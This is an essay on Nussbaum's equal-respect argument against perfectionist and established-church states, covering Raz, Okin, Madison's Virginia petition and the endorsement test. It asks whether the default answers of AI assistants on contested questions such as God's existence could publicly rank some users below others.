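# Nussbaum's anti-establishment argument for political liberalism and the default answers of AI assistants

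## The question and the ideas it needs

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher at the University of Chicago, argues in *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism* (2011) that a government should not adopt one view of the good life, religious or secular, as the official one, even if it leaves everybody free to live otherwise. She argues that doing so ranks citizens who reject the official view below the rest, and she thinks an established church wrongs people in the same way. Her argument is part of a long debate in political philosophy about state neutrality, the idea that a state should not take sides among its citizens' conceptions of the good.

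Nussbaum was writing about governments. But AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now answer questions about God, sex and how to live for enormous numbers of people. When nobody has asked for a particular viewpoint, the answers depend heavily on how a few companies built the assistants. Do some of those answers rank some users below others?

Suppose a user about whom an AI assistant knows nothing asks it, "Is there a God?" The assistant might answer yes, answer no, or only describe what theists, atheists and agnostics think.

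Suppose the user is a devout Muslim and the assistant answers no. It has contradicted her, but a colleague might do the same over lunch, and contradiction is not an insult. If she has a complaint, it must be that a product meant to serve everyone has treated her deepest conviction as a mistake. She may wonder whether its makers think of people like her as ordinary users or as a backward exception. An atheist who gets a yes could make the same complaint.

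The survey of views may solve the problem, but much depends on the wording, because a survey can imply a doctrine of its own. All of these users can accept "people disagree about this", but many believers would reject "these are all valid paths" because they hold that only one path leads to salvation. "It comes down to personal faith" will irritate both a Catholic who thinks philosophy can prove that God exists and an atheist who thinks the evidence settles the matter.

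### Doctrines, and two ways for a state to be liberal

A *comprehensive doctrine* is a religious or secular view about what is of value in life as a whole, not only in politics. Examples are Catholicism and utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Such a doctrine need not contain an ideal to aim at. Nussbaum (2016), in *Liberalismo Perfeccionista y Liberalismo Político (Parte I)*, a Spanish translation of the first half of her article, mentions astrology, which at times guided politics but gave people no good life to strive for, since it held that the stars had already fixed everything.

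*Perfectionist liberalism* is the view that a liberal state may rest on, and promote, a particular ideal of the good life. Nussbaum's main example is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose ideal was autonomy, roughly the power to direct one's own life. An older example is John Stuart Mill who, on her reading, was enthusiastic about Auguste Comte's hope that a godless creed of sympathy would replace the existing religions, with generous state sponsorship and no compulsion. A ban on coercion would not rule out this kind of sponsorship.

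*Political liberalism* is the view that a state should rest on moral principles that people with different comprehensive doctrines can all accept. Charles Larmore proposed it, John Rawls worked it out in the most detail, and Nussbaum adopted it from them. A political liberal defends freedom of worship, for example, on the ground that citizens are equals and each needs room to work out religious questions. Both a Baptist and an atheist can accept that reason. But a Baptist who thinks other religions are in error could not accept a defense based on the premise that many religions are objectively good.

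Rawls (1989), in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, uses the term *overlapping consensus* for cases where people with different comprehensive doctrines support the same political principles. He compares the shared principles to a module that fits onto many doctrines. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a real example, or close to one. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher whom Nussbaum credits with work on the draft, thought that contributors from countries as different as Egypt and China could agree on a list of rights because they left the metaphysics out. An overlapping consensus differs from a truce, which people keep only as long as it suits them, because its parties think the principles are morally right.

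Principles with moral content exclude some views, so a political liberal state can condemn slavery and need not pretend that a slaveholder's creed is as acceptable as any other. Nussbaum departs from Rawls on where to draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable doctrines. For Rawls, a "reasonable" doctrine is more or less coherent, gives guidance when values conflict, and normally belongs to a tradition of thought. Nussbaum (2017), in *Liberalismo Perfeccionista y Liberalismo Político (Parte II)*, objects that central Christian teachings fail this test by design. Many Christian philosophers present the Trinity, one God in three persons, as a contradiction that humbles the intellect.

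So she keeps only an ethical test. An *ethically reasonable* person respects fellow citizens as equals, and an ethically reasonable doctrine is one that such a person can hold, however well or badly anyone argues for it, so astrology passes. The test also bars officials from announcing that one citizen's creed has better grounds than another's, because that already denigrates the second citizen.

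### Force and respect

Why should a state hold back from promoting a view of the good life if the view is true?

One kind of answer starts from force. Laws come with fines and police, and people who use force on others owe them a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* entry states the requirement as a formula, which amounts to this: a coercive law *L* passes exactly when every person *i* among those it governs has a good enough reason, *R<sub>i</sub>*, to support it. Suppose *L* fines shops for opening on Sunday and the only argument for it is that God commanded a day of rest. A Hindu shopkeeper has no *R<sub>i</sub>*, and the law fails. An argument that workers need a day off in common might do better. (Theorists disagree about whether *R<sub>i</sub>* must be the same reason for everybody.)

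Rawls held that "political power is always coercive power". If so, the requirement covers everything a state does, but it is not clear that he is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* gives the examples of legally recognising different forms of marriage and spending money from a state lottery. Neither obviously coerces anyone, yet citizens seem to owe each other reasons for both. The same encyclopedia's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of a state that subsidises art because it thinks art improves people's lives. A subsidy paid for by taxes could be called coercive because taxes are compulsory, so *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* stipulates that the money comes from a voluntary lottery. It allows that someone who thinks all state action is coercive could still call the subsidy indirect coercion.

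Philosophers have not settled whether coercion explains the requirement of public justification. Bird (2013), in *Coercion and public justification*, denies that it does so at all and bases the requirement on democratic citizens' standing as co-authors of their laws. Boettcher (2016), in *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification*, replies that the coerciveness of basic institutions is still part of the reason for the requirement, even though what needs justifying is political decision-making about those institutions, not coercion as such. The debate continued in *Public Reason, Coercion, and Overlapping Consensus* (2024).

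Nussbaum bases her argument on equal respect. Larmore's argument about coercion also appeals to respect, but they disagree about what triggers the duty. In the formulations that made his view well known, Larmore says it is the threat of force, while Nussbaum thinks a public message is enough, even without force. In the University of Chicago Law Review, Nussbaum wrote that she keeps comprehensive ideas out of the justification of political principles "in order that we may show equal respect to citizens" who disagree about them.

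Nussbaum argues, roughly, that respect means regarding and treating people as ends, and has little to do with admiring them. It applies to people and not directly to their doctrines. But people depend so heavily on their doctrines when they look for meaning in their lives that a government that denigrates a doctrine also suggests that the people who hold it are worth less. She calls this *expressive subordination*, which means being publicly ranked below others, with or without force. American law has a related idea, the *endorsement test*, under which courts consider whether an informed observer would see a government act as approving or disapproving of a religion.

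Nussbaum grants that friends often show respect by telling each other frankly that they are wrong, but she gives two reasons why governments are different. First, a government addressing millions cannot judge, as a friend can, when to press a point and how hard. Second, and more important in her view, a government shapes everyone's life chances. If it declares Christianity best, non-Christians have reason to expect that their liberties and opportunities will reflect that ranking. A Christian who urges a friend to convert gives no such reason. In the *background culture*, Rawls's term for civil society, people and groups remain free to criticise and try to convert one another.

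The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a good reply from perfectionists. People can revise their beliefs, so a state that favours a sound ideal and gives its reasons is treating citizens as rational agents. On that understanding, respect does not require neutrality. The entry also describes a tension in any view with a test as lenient as Nussbaum's. If we respect people for their capacity to respond to reasons, it is hard to see why that respect should protect beliefs that owe almost nothing to reasons. Nussbaum can partly answer this, because the faculties she wants the state to respect include conscience, and someone can search earnestly for the meaning of life while reasoning badly. I think much of the disagreement is about whether an earnest search earns the same protection as a well-reasoned one.

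Unlike a state, a private company such as OpenAI cannot fine a user who disagrees with ChatGPT about God. The user can also close the window, so an argument from force does not apply. Some theorists extend "coercion" to cover pressure from social structures, but that complaint would be about people's dependence on the product, regardless of what it answered about God. Bird's argument does not apply either, because users are not co-authors of a company's rules. An argument from equal respect might apply, because on Nussbaum's account a message can wrong people even when nobody forces them to do anything.

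Nussbaum's argument might not extend to AI companies, because only one of her two reasons for singling out governments applies to them, and only in part. A developer settles many of its assistant's habits in advance, for strangers, much as a government addresses a public, although the assistant, unlike a proclamation, can adjust to a person during a conversation. The reason she gives more weight does not apply, because an AI company does not decide who may vote or hold office. On a plain reading of her article, a company belongs to the background culture along with newspapers and churches, and may promote what it likes. Anyone who wants to extend the argument has to show that an assistant resembles a government in some respect that matters and that a newspaper lacks.

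### Where a default answer comes from

A *default output* is what an assistant says when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for a particular viewpoint. The *developer* is the company that trains the assistant and sets its default behaviour. Default outputs have several sources, and the developer controls some of them better than others.

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. At that stage it has no settled answer to "Is there a God?" and may continue the question as a sermon or as an argument on an internet forum, depending on the surrounding text. The developer then trains it to behave as an assistant. People write examples of good answers, human raters or other models compare candidate answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If raters tend to prefer a tactful survey of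 views to a flat no, the assistant will become more likely to give surveys, even if the developer never wrote a rule about God.

Developers also write rules for how the assistant should behave, including on contested subjects. These rules can guide the raters, and in some methods another model grades answers against them. The last influence is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins and that users often do not see. The developer writes the system prompt in its own app, so there it helps to produce the default. Elsewhere, the business deploying the model can write one. If a Catholic publisher instructs its assistant to answer in line with Church teaching, then "yes, there is a God" is the publisher's answer, not a default.

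The same goes for a user who asks for the case for God as Thomas Aquinas would have made it. The assistant may write "God exists" without qualification, and no sensible reader will take this for the developer's verdict, because the user asked for Aquinas's argument. When the assistant takes a stance by default, no user has asked for it, so the developer is the most obvious party left to hold responsible. Defaults are therefore the place to look for anything like an official view.

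A model's wording is partly random, so a default is a tendency across many answers, and a single rude reply is poor evidence of one. Training can also produce a tendency that nobody intended. The lack of intent matters a good deal if the wrong requires somebody to have taken a position, but less than it may seem if the wrong lies in what an answer conveys to its readers.

The question about any given default is whether it only disagrees with some users, which Nussbaum thinks private parties may do freely, or also gives those users good reason to think they count for less than other users. She has not said that software can do the latter, and there seems to be no published work that applies her argument to AI assistants. Applying it to companies rather than states extends the argument, and that extension could fail even if the argument is entirely right about governments.

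## A state that promotes personal autonomy: Nussbaum against Raz

Whether Nussbaum's argument can extend to a company depends on which of its steps require the actor to be a government. She developed it against the liberal state that Joseph Raz described in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). That state is a hard test for her argument because it persecutes nobody. It tries to ensure that its citizens have many good options and choose for themselves, and many secular readers would be happy to live there.

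### What Raz wants a state to promote

Raz holds that autonomy makes lives better, in work and love as much as in politics. But having choices is not enough to make someone autonomous. Raz imagines a man stuck in a pit who can decide when to sleep and when to move about, but nothing that matters. He also imagines a woman alone on an island with a carnivorous animal that is hunting her. Her choices matter, but they are all about not getting eaten, so she has no chance to shape her life. Both lack what Raz calls an adequate range of options, and he wants governments to provide one.

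The options also have to be good. Raz thinks an autonomous murderer is, if anything, worse than one who lacks autonomy, and a government has no reason to keep murder available as an option. But if monastic Christianity were the only good way to live, a government that owed its citizens only good options would owe them just one, and they would have nothing to choose between. So to explain why people need many options, Raz needs a further claim he calls *pluralism*, that many ways of life are good, including ways that no single person could combine. As Nussbaum reads him, he wants governments to base their principles on the truth of pluralism, and he wants citizens to believe it so that they can comfortably leave alone neighbours whose lives they dislike.

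Pluralism in this sense concerns ways of life that one person cannot combine, such as living as a follower of Nietzsche and as a Christian. It claims more than that a good life has several ingredients, such as being both an excellent professor and an excellent parent. The weak form of Raz's pluralism is the view that such incompatible lives are morally acceptable and that each has virtues, worth pursuing for themselves, that people who live otherwise must do without. The strong form adds at least one further claim, for instance that no impersonal standard fully ranks those virtues. Raz thinks valuing autonomy commits people to the strong form. His argument for toleration uses only the weak form, but Nussbaum thinks even that is too much to ask.

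### Citizens who cannot agree

Some people have thought about directing their own lives in Raz's sense and do not want to. Nussbaum, in *Political Soul-Making and the Imminent Demise of Liberal Education* (2006), mentions the Amish adult, the career soldier and the Roman Catholic. Each may think that a life under the right authority is better than a self-directed one, and still fully respect the rights of people who disagree.

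Pluralism is harder still to accept for believers who think that other religions are in error. Some religious leaders have moved towards it. Nussbaum notes that Pope John Paul II accepted in 1995 that there were several routes to salvation, including, surprisingly, Hinduism. But even tolerant believers usually exclude atheists, and many atheists regard all religion as a big mistake. Utilitarians typically think that Kantians are wrong about ethics, and a serious Marxist cannot grant that bourgeois morality is objectively true. Raz would therefore base the state on beliefs that Nussbaum thinks hardly any of its members hold.

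Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that nobody could live in peace with neighbours they believed to be damned, so he proposed prohibiting that belief through a civil religion and banishing anyone who would not give it up. Raz proposes nothing so drastic, but Nussbaum thinks he makes a related mistake in supposing that toleration needs pluralism. A Catholic who is certain that her neighbour is wrong about God can still tolerate him out of respect.

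### The argument in steps

Nussbaum gives her argument in continuous prose. The steps below are hers, but the numbering and some of the order are a reconstruction.

1. A state's institutions govern its citizens' lives pervasively, and shape their liberties and opportunities.
2. Raz's state builds those institutions on the doctrine that autonomous lives are better and that many incompatible ways of life are good.
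3. Many citizens who respect others as equals cannot in good conscience accept that doctrine.
4. So the government tells these citizens, every day, that their own view is wrong and that a rival view is right. It may also try to convert them.
5. People's doctrines lie so deep in their search for meaning that a government cannot publicly denigrate a doctrine without suggesting that its followers are worth less.
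6. So the government publicly ranks these citizens below others, even if it tolerates them. This is expressive subordination.
7. Expressive subordination is also the wrong in an established church, including a church that nobody has to join.
8. So Raz's state wrongs its citizens in the way that an established church does.

Nussbaum attributes the licence to convert people, in step 4, to Raz partly because, she reports, he explicitly accepted it when he discussed his work at a Chicago workshop in 2008. She also thinks it follows naturally from his book. For step 7 she draws on James Madison and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who both thought that even a mild establishment denies some citizens equal standing.

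"Every day" may sound like an exaggeration. In the discussion under *Autonomy v Respect*, a Butterflies and Wheels blog post about Nussbaum, one participant finds it hard to picture a state wandering the landscape and making pronouncements about human flourishing. This objection has some force, because if autonomy appears only in the background reasoning of a few judges, most citizens will never receive the message. Step 4 is much stronger where officials speak, as in school lessons, public campaigns and presidential speeches.

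Extending the argument to AI assistants would raise the opposite difficulty. Assistants constantly make statements to users, which fits step 4, but step 1 would need a replacement.

Nussbaum thinks it makes no difference that Raz's doctrine is secular. None of the steps in her argument mentions God. A Calvinist has the same complaint whether the official doctrine is Catholicism, Raz's autonomy or Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, because in each case her government has announced that people like her live by the wrong doctrine.

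An official doctrine that favours argument across the whole of life takes a side against believers who think that faith is a better guide. This is a problem for a secular perfectionist who says that his doctrine, unlike a creed, makes no one an outsider because anyone can examine the arguments for it. Nussbaum also has a political worry. Many people suspect that liberalism is itself a religion, and they would have a point if Raz's version were the only one.

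### Political autonomy

Nussbaum does care whether people can run their own lives. She and Rawls defend what he calls *political autonomy*, which citizens have when they can actually leave one way of life for another. Adults need the legal freedom to change religion or occupation, and children need to learn enough about the alternatives to be able to choose later. Unlike Raz's state, a state that protects political autonomy does not endorse the view that a self-directed life is better than an obedient one.

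Nussbaum explains this with the idea of *capabilities*, meaning real opportunities that people may use or ignore. The state makes decent health care available and does not penalise unhealthy choices. It protects the free exercise of religion without recommending that anyone be religious. It gives everyone the vote but does not make voting compulsory, because some religious doctrines forbid it. She makes exceptions for children when their opportunities as adults depend on what they actually do as children. For example, someone who never learns to read as a child can make little use of a free press as an adult.

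In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Nussbaum finds it plausible that the Court was right, since the children had enough education to be citizens and to leave the community if they wished, and the state had not completely undermined the Amish way of life. But she calls weighing these aims "a difficult balancing act".

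Nussbaum's state may never tell Amish adults that "Autonomy is a general good in human lives" and that their lives are therefore poorer than those of people who threw off authority. She thinks a state should probably avoid even the notion of autonomy, because of its historical links to the rejection of religious sources of meaning.

The difference between Nussbaum and Raz may be only one of wording. Two states could run the same schools and protect the same freedom to leave a community, but give different reasons. An Amish father whose daughter leaves for the city loses her in either state. Nussbaum accepts that her recommendations may largely coincide with those of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, whose liberalism is closer to Raz's.

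Rawls admits that political autonomy will put more pressure on some doctrines than on others, because people who get used to choosing as citizens may want to choose in the rest of their lives too. Nussbaum agrees, but adds that it might make some people long for certainty elsewhere. She thinks states owe citizens equal respect, which doesn't require giving every doctrine an equal chance of keeping its followers. If the wrong in Raz's state is its message, changing what the state says is enough to remove it. This won't much help someone who thinks the main harm is the slow loss of Amish communities.

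### Who counts as reasonable

The citizens in step 3 are reasonable in Nussbaum's ethical sense. Rawls and Larmore want more than that, and both try to separate disagreements that come from careless thinking from those that persist when everyone reasons well. Rawls attributes the second kind to the *burdens of judgment*: the evidence is complex, people weigh it differently, and they have had different experiences. A Lutheran and a Buddhist who disagree for such reasons have no reason to look down on each other. Rawls worries that they might look down on someone, such as an astrologer, whose doctrine seems to rest on a simple mistake.

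Nussbaum thinks this would alienate the believers Rawls most wants to persuade. She recalls that Dante, trying to understand the Trinity, compared himself to a geometer who cannot square the circle. She also cites Augustine's view that God gives grace for no reason, but that people must accept it as just. Reform Judaism fails Rawls's test for another reason. It leaves each believer to interpret the moral law for herself and gives tradition no moral weight, while Rawls expects a reasonable doctrine to draw on a tradition. If these doctrines count as reasonable only because they are familiar, a believer in healing crystals can fairly ask why hers does not.

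Nussbaum disagrees with Larmore about faith. Larmore stresses that people on both sides of a reasonable disagreement can have good arguments, and Nussbaum takes him to mean that faith is a lesser ground for belief. Many religious citizens think it is the best ground there could be. On her reading, then, Larmore's theory starts from a disputed doctrine about knowledge, though it was supposed to avoid such doctrines.

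Nussbaum admits that her own test has a drawback, since it gives up the distinction between mere error and more respectable disagreement. But it extends respect to more people, and it suits authoritarian religions better. Someone who thinks that finding the truth is easy, because one only has to listen to the right authority, will not accept that religious questions are especially hard, but may still accept that other people should have room to answer them.

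Nussbaum herself points out a gap in this argument. If respect means leaving people room to reach their own conclusions, it is not obvious why it applies to questions about salvation but not arithmetic, since a state that teaches everybody that 2 + 2 = 4 does not wrong anyone. She thinks an account of how central the search for ultimate meaning is to human life could explain the difference, but she does not offer one.

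Other critics think her test is still too narrow. al-Gharbi (2016), in *Epistemological Pluralism, Cognitive Liberalism & Authentic Choice*, objects that she avoids controversial doctrines but makes an exception for her own ideas of respect, justice and equality. He would judge practices by what is ethically reasonable in their own society, whether or not they match Western liberal norms. Nussbaum can admit that she has moral commitments, because she never said political liberalism was neutral about everything. The objection is more troubling where people sincerely disagree about what equality means, as when a patriarch says his wife is his equal and has a different role. But his wife may want to appeal to something beyond local standards, especially if men like him set them.

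### From ranking doctrines to ranking people

Step 5 is the most doubtful. Governments contradict their citizens all the time. Some visitors to a state museum are creationists for whom Genesis is as important as anything in life. The museum contradicts their belief by telling them that the Earth is billions of years old, but this does not seem to make them second-class citizens.

Rawls treats the main conclusions of science as common ground for political argument. Nussbaum remarks that this raises hard questions about citizens who reject science but respect everybody else, but she does not answer them. Her point about life chances may help answer them. A government label on a fossil gives a creationist no reason to expect worse treatment from a court, but she would have some reason to worry if the same government called her way of life stunted.

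So step 5 is more convincing for official verdicts on how people live than for official statements of fact. "There is no God" falls in between. It is a claim about what exists, but if her government said it, a nun could hardly avoid also taking it as a verdict that she has wasted her life.

Nussbaum cannot rely only on how deeply people hold their doctrines. A white supremacist may have built his whole identity around his doctrine, and she wants the state to condemn it. If an official attack on a deeply held doctrine always disrespects its holder, the state disrespects him. If it doesn't always do so, a perfectionist can ask why promoting autonomy disrespects the Amish.

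Nussbaum says that racists keep their freedom of speech unless they pose an imminent threat to public order, although they would have to amend the constitution before passing the laws they want. So she thinks a state can condemn a doctrine and still protect the person who holds it. To preserve the Amish complaint, she needs a further principle, perhaps that a state may rank doctrines only by whether they accept other people as equals. This principle would fit the rest of what she says, but it would make attitude to equality the relevant difference between the racist and the Amish farmer. The depth of their convictions would then explain much less than step 5 suggests.

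The perfectionist Steven Wall criticizes Nussbaum's understanding of respect in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect* (2014). He agrees with her that political liberals use "reasonable" ambiguously, but he would resolve the ambiguity the other way. He argues that an adequate account of respect for persons must consider something about how they form their beliefs. If so, Rawls and Larmore were right to include tests of reasoning in their accounts of reasonableness, and perfectionists can also give an attractive account of respect.

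Wall adds that political liberalism has drawbacks. The best conception of justice may be one that some reasonable citizens could reject, in which case a political liberal state could not adopt it. Nussbaum's lenient test makes this more likely because it counts more people as reasonable.

Nussbaum's 2011 article already contains part of a reply. In it, she objects to officials judging the grounds of anyone's religion and warns that few doctrines would fare well if they did. If a Christian wants the state to look down on astrology, an astrologer can ask whether belief in the Trinity has better grounds. This is a good reason not to let officials make such judgments, but it does not show that Wall is wrong about respect. A person can think that reasons matter to respect and still not trust a government to assess them.

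Another defence of perfectionism holds that respect lies in how a state reaches its decisions. A committee does not insult a member by outvoting her if it has listened to her and answered her objections. A judge's ruling cannot be neutral between the parties, but the loser has had a chance to present evidence and hear the court's reasons. Some psychological evidence suggests that people value such treatment for itself and see a chance to speak as a sign that they belong. On this view, a state could hear out the Amish, give them a serious answer and then promote autonomy without disrespecting them.

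Committees and courts are not a very close comparison, because they mostly settle questions that somebody has to settle, and no government has to decide whether autonomous lives are best. If a fair procedure were enough for respect, a parliament could also establish a national church without disrespecting Hindus and atheists, as long as they all had a say in a scrupulous debate first. Anyone who thinks they could still complain of disrespect must accept that the content of the decision matters too. Nussbaum wants doctrines to have room to develop, and she also wants governments not to disparage them. A fair hearing gives doctrines that room, but the government may still disparage them through its decision.

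### Perfectionists with a different ideal

Some perfectionists would change what the state promotes or how it justifies doing so. Matthew Kramer, a philosopher at Cambridge, dislikes states that set out to improve their citizens. According to Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, he compares such a state to a village busybody who gives her neighbours homemade fudge to inspire them to live properly.

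Kramer nevertheless supports public money for the arts. *Arts, Excellence, and Warranted Self-Respect* argues that outstanding achievements help to create the conditions in which every citizen can justifiably feel strong self-respect. A state that acted for this reason would not need to tell an Amish farmer that anything was wrong with his life, so it would avoid much of step 4. It would still have to decide officially what counts as outstanding, and a citizen whose religion forbids images may doubt that a national sculpture prize contributes much to her self-respect.

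Tahzib rejects the comparison with the busybody. A busybody meddles in things that are none of her business, but if states have a duty to help citizens live well, as Tahzib thinks they do, then how well citizens live is the state's business. He says that Kramer's objection assumes, without proving it, that states have no such duty.

Tahzib's idea of a *political perfectionism* bears more directly on Nussbaum's argument. He accepts that a state should justify its principles to all reasonable citizens, because doing so creates a kind of civic friendship among them. But he thinks a state can meet this requirement and still promote the good life. If he is right, step 3 is false for some forms of perfectionism, because no reasonable citizen would have to live under an ideal she could not accept.

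Whether such an ideal exists depends on who counts as reasonable. Nussbaum would include an Amish woman who thinks that worldly excellence is vanity, as long as she respects other people as equals. It is hard to think of an ideal for the whole of life that she could share with Raz. A stricter definition might exclude her, but then the state could claim to have justified itself to every reasonable person without having justified itself to her.

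In *A perfectionist original position?*, Cécile Laborde raises a different worry about Tahzib's later book, *A Perfectionist Theory of Justice*. The book combines perfectionism with the method of asking what people would agree to under idealised conditions. Laborde calls the combination ingenious but unstable, and questions whether it can firmly secure equal basic liberties.

### Okin's objection

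Nussbaum thinks the best argument against political liberalism comes from the feminist political theorist Susan Moller Okin. Okin thought most religions and traditional cultures were fundamentally sexist. Rawls asks their followers to accept women as equal citizens, but he doesn't ask them to accept that women are equal in theology or in the afterlife, and Okin thought he asked too little. A girl who hears every week that God made her to obey men may not feel equal to them, even if she knows she will be able to vote.

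Okin wanted to eliminate such doctrines as far as possible through public persuasion, without censorship. Nussbaum reads John Stuart Mill as having a similar hope. He thought stereotypes about women would fade if people exposed them to evidence and argument, but not in a culture that had stopped valuing argument.

Nussbaum replied to Okin before 2011, in passages that Butterflies and Wheels reproduces. She wrote that liberals who think autonomous lives are better than hierarchical ones are "bound to play favorites among the religions" when they use the state to promote that view. Okin could readily have accepted this as a description, because she thought some religions deserved to be disfavored.

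In her fuller answer in the 2011 article, Nussbaum says that the state, including its schools, may use rational argument against demeaning stereotypes, because the equality of citizens is one of the state's own principles. She concedes that this will probably be slower and harder if the wider culture does not change too. But she thinks most religions have revised their views on women along with the societies around them, and that some did so before those societies.

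Nussbaum's example of the Catholic Church only partly supports her argument. She says that lay Catholics and much of the clergy in the United States favour ordaining women, while the hierarchy refuses, and she admits that a centralised, international church is especially hard to change.

Nussbaum puts more weight on the principle that politics has no legitimate authority to speak about the afterlife or about who should be a priest. But a father who believes that God put men in charge will probably not confine that belief to church. A state that says nothing about his theology avoids ranking him below his neighbours, but it also leaves his daughter to deal with his belief that she should be subordinate to men. Nussbaum thinks the state owes the daughter equal rights, an education and a real chance to leave. Okin worries that by the time the daughter is old enough to leave, she may have learned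 that a good woman would not want to.

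## An established church that forces no one

Nussbaum's case against Raz's state depends on comparing it to an established church. Established churches have often jailed dissenters or kept them out of public office, but anyone can object to that without a theory about public messages. Her comparison therefore needs an establishment that does neither and still wrongs the people outside it. Her main example is a tax that Virginia considered in 1784 and 1785.

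### Virginia's tax for ministers

Colonial Virginia had an established Anglican church and taxed people to pay for it. In the years before the Revolution, according to Schlager Group's *James Madison’s Memorial and Remonstrance against Religious Assessments*, the colony also jailed scores of ministers, mostly Baptists, for preaching without a licence. Virginia suspended the church taxes in 1776 and repealed them in 1779. Private giving to the clergy was falling too, and Patrick Henry and other leading politicians backed a bill that would tax Virginians to support "Teachers of the Christian Religion", meaning ministers.

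The bill let each taxpayer choose which Christian denomination received the money. Quakers and Mennonites, who had no paid clergy, could put their share into a general fund and spend it on their own kind of worship. If a taxpayer chose no denomination, the money went to schools. The preamble, reproduced in Monticello's *A Bill Establishing a Provision for Teachers of the Christian Religion*, justified the tax by the good effects of Christian knowledge on morals and public peace, without claiming that Christianity was true.

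James Madison wrote an anonymous petition against the bill, the *Memorial and Remonstrance* (1785). CSAC's *Religious Freedom in Virginia, 1784–1786* (2024) counts more than eighty petitions against the tax and only a handful in favour. The legislature shelved the bill and in January 1786 passed Thomas Jefferson's statute for religious freedom instead.

In her 2011 article, Nussbaum describes the bill as a tax to support the Anglican Church, with permission for everyone else to redirect their payments to their own churches. She thinks Madison still objected to the mere announcement that the Anglican Church was the state church. But the bill contained no such announcement and did not make Anglicanism the default, since unassigned money went to schools. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Tax on Religion* notes that the resolution behind the bill supported a tax to benefit all Christian sects, including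 dissenters. Some opponents did suspect that Episcopal ministers would gain most, as CSAC points out, and this suspicion may have influenced Nussbaum's version. Her book *Liberty of Conscience* (2008) is closer to the record. In a passage quoted in *The Wages of Advocacy*, a First Things review of the book, she describes Christianity as the religion the state prefers.

With this correction, the outsiders were people such as Jewish Virginians rather than Baptists. A Baptist could send his tax to Baptist ministers, but a Jewish Virginian could only let his go to schools while his neighbours paid for their own clergy.

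The bill also involved force, since sheriffs would have collected the tax from unwilling people. Madison warned that an authority able to take three pence for one establishment could force people to conform to another. Virginia would have been a pure case of establishment without force if it had declared Christianity its official religion and collected no tax.

Madison might still have objected. He wrote that the bill "degrades from the equal rank of Citizens" everyone whose religious opinions do not conform to the legislature's. This is the petition's strongest support for Nussbaum. But it comes in a paragraph about persecution, where he calls the bill the first step on a path that ends with the Inquisition. He may have objected to the loss of rank in itself, or because he expected persecution to follow.

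Nussbaum also relies on Madison's line that people enter society "on equal conditions". In the petition, this means that nobody gives up more of their natural rights than anyone else. Madison uses it to complain about unequal burdens and exemptions, including the special treatment of Quakers and Mennonites. The reviewer in First Things, the law professor Steven D. Smith, points out that Nussbaum favours exemptions of this kind.

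Smith also denies that equality is Madison's central argument. The petition begins with the theological argument that people owe their Creator a duty that comes before any claim society has on them. Later Madison argues that the bill would slow the spread of Christianity, and he calls other faiths false religions.

In *Reply*, Nussbaum (2009) answers a similar complaint about Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island. Williams filled his writings with scripture, but she thinks his conclusions about liberty of conscience stand without it. Madison's case is mixed. His complaint about unequal burdens needs only the premise that people are by nature equally free, which he took from Virginia's Declaration of Rights. But his claim that religion lies wholly outside society's authority seems to need the prior duty to a Creator, which an atheist would reject.

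Jefferson's statute is in some ways a better test of Nussbaum's view than Henry's tax. It opens by stating that "Almighty God hath created the mind free" and then guarantees that religious opinions will not affect anyone's civil capacities. The law therefore gave atheists in Virginia full legal protection, even though its first line contradicted their view. Smith thinks Nussbaum's principles would make this preamble suspect, and he counts that against them. She could accept the result. Smith reports that she also thinks the words "under God" in the Pledge of Allegiance are unconstitutional. But then she has to hold that the statute slightly demoted atheists while it protected them, and many people who share her dislike of Henry's tax will not agree with that.

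### What an informed observer would see

Two centuries later, the argument was over a Christmas display that the city of Pawtucket, Rhode Island, put up every year in a park in its shopping district. As Nussbaum describes it, the display included a house for Santa Claus, reindeer, carolers, a clown, an elephant, a teddy bear and a banner with the words "SEASONS GREETINGS". It also included a nativity scene, with figures over five feet tall, that the city had bought in 1973 for $1,365. Some residents and the American Civil Liberties Union sued over the nativity scene, and in *Lynch v. Donnelly* (1984) the US Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four.

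Justice Sandra Day O'Connor voted with the majority but wrote separately to propose the endorsement test. The First Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits an "establishment of religion", and O'Connor thought this barred governments from making religion relevant to anyone's standing in the political community. A government that endorses a religion sends nonadherents the message that they are "outsiders, not full members of the political community", and adherents the message that they are favoured insiders. Official disapproval has the opposite effect.

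Judges applying the test ask how an observer who knows the history and the setting, rather than the resident who sued, would understand the government's act. In Pawtucket the observer would know that the nativity scene had been part of the display for over forty years and stood near a teddy bear. O'Connor concluded that the city had not endorsed Christianity. In 1989 the Court used her test to reject a nativity scene that stood by itself in a county courthouse.

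Brownstein (2001), in *A Decent Respect for Religious Liberty and Religious Equality*, groups the test with equality law. He argues that the issue is a person's status and compares it to the harm that segregated schools did to black children.

Nussbaum uses a similar comparison in *Liberty of Conscience*. She argues that people often can't stay away from a public display. Anyone with business at the state house has to walk past whatever is in front of it, and someone who avoids a public park because of a monument loses the use of it. More importantly, she thinks staying away doesn't prevent the wrong, because a message can lower people's standing even if they never see it. A "Whites only" sign on a public drinking fountain demeans all the black people in a town, including those who never go near it.

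The example is convincing, but it does not show that the message alone wronged people. The sign also kept them from drinking, and it belonged to a system that kept them from voting and from decent schools. Suppose instead that a town lets everyone use the fountain but puts up a plaque praising white people as its best citizens. Most people would think the plaque wrongs black residents although it takes nothing from them, so a message alone can wrong people. Unlike the plaque, a nativity scene between a clown and an elephant does not explicitly rank people, so its critics have to show that it implies a ranking.

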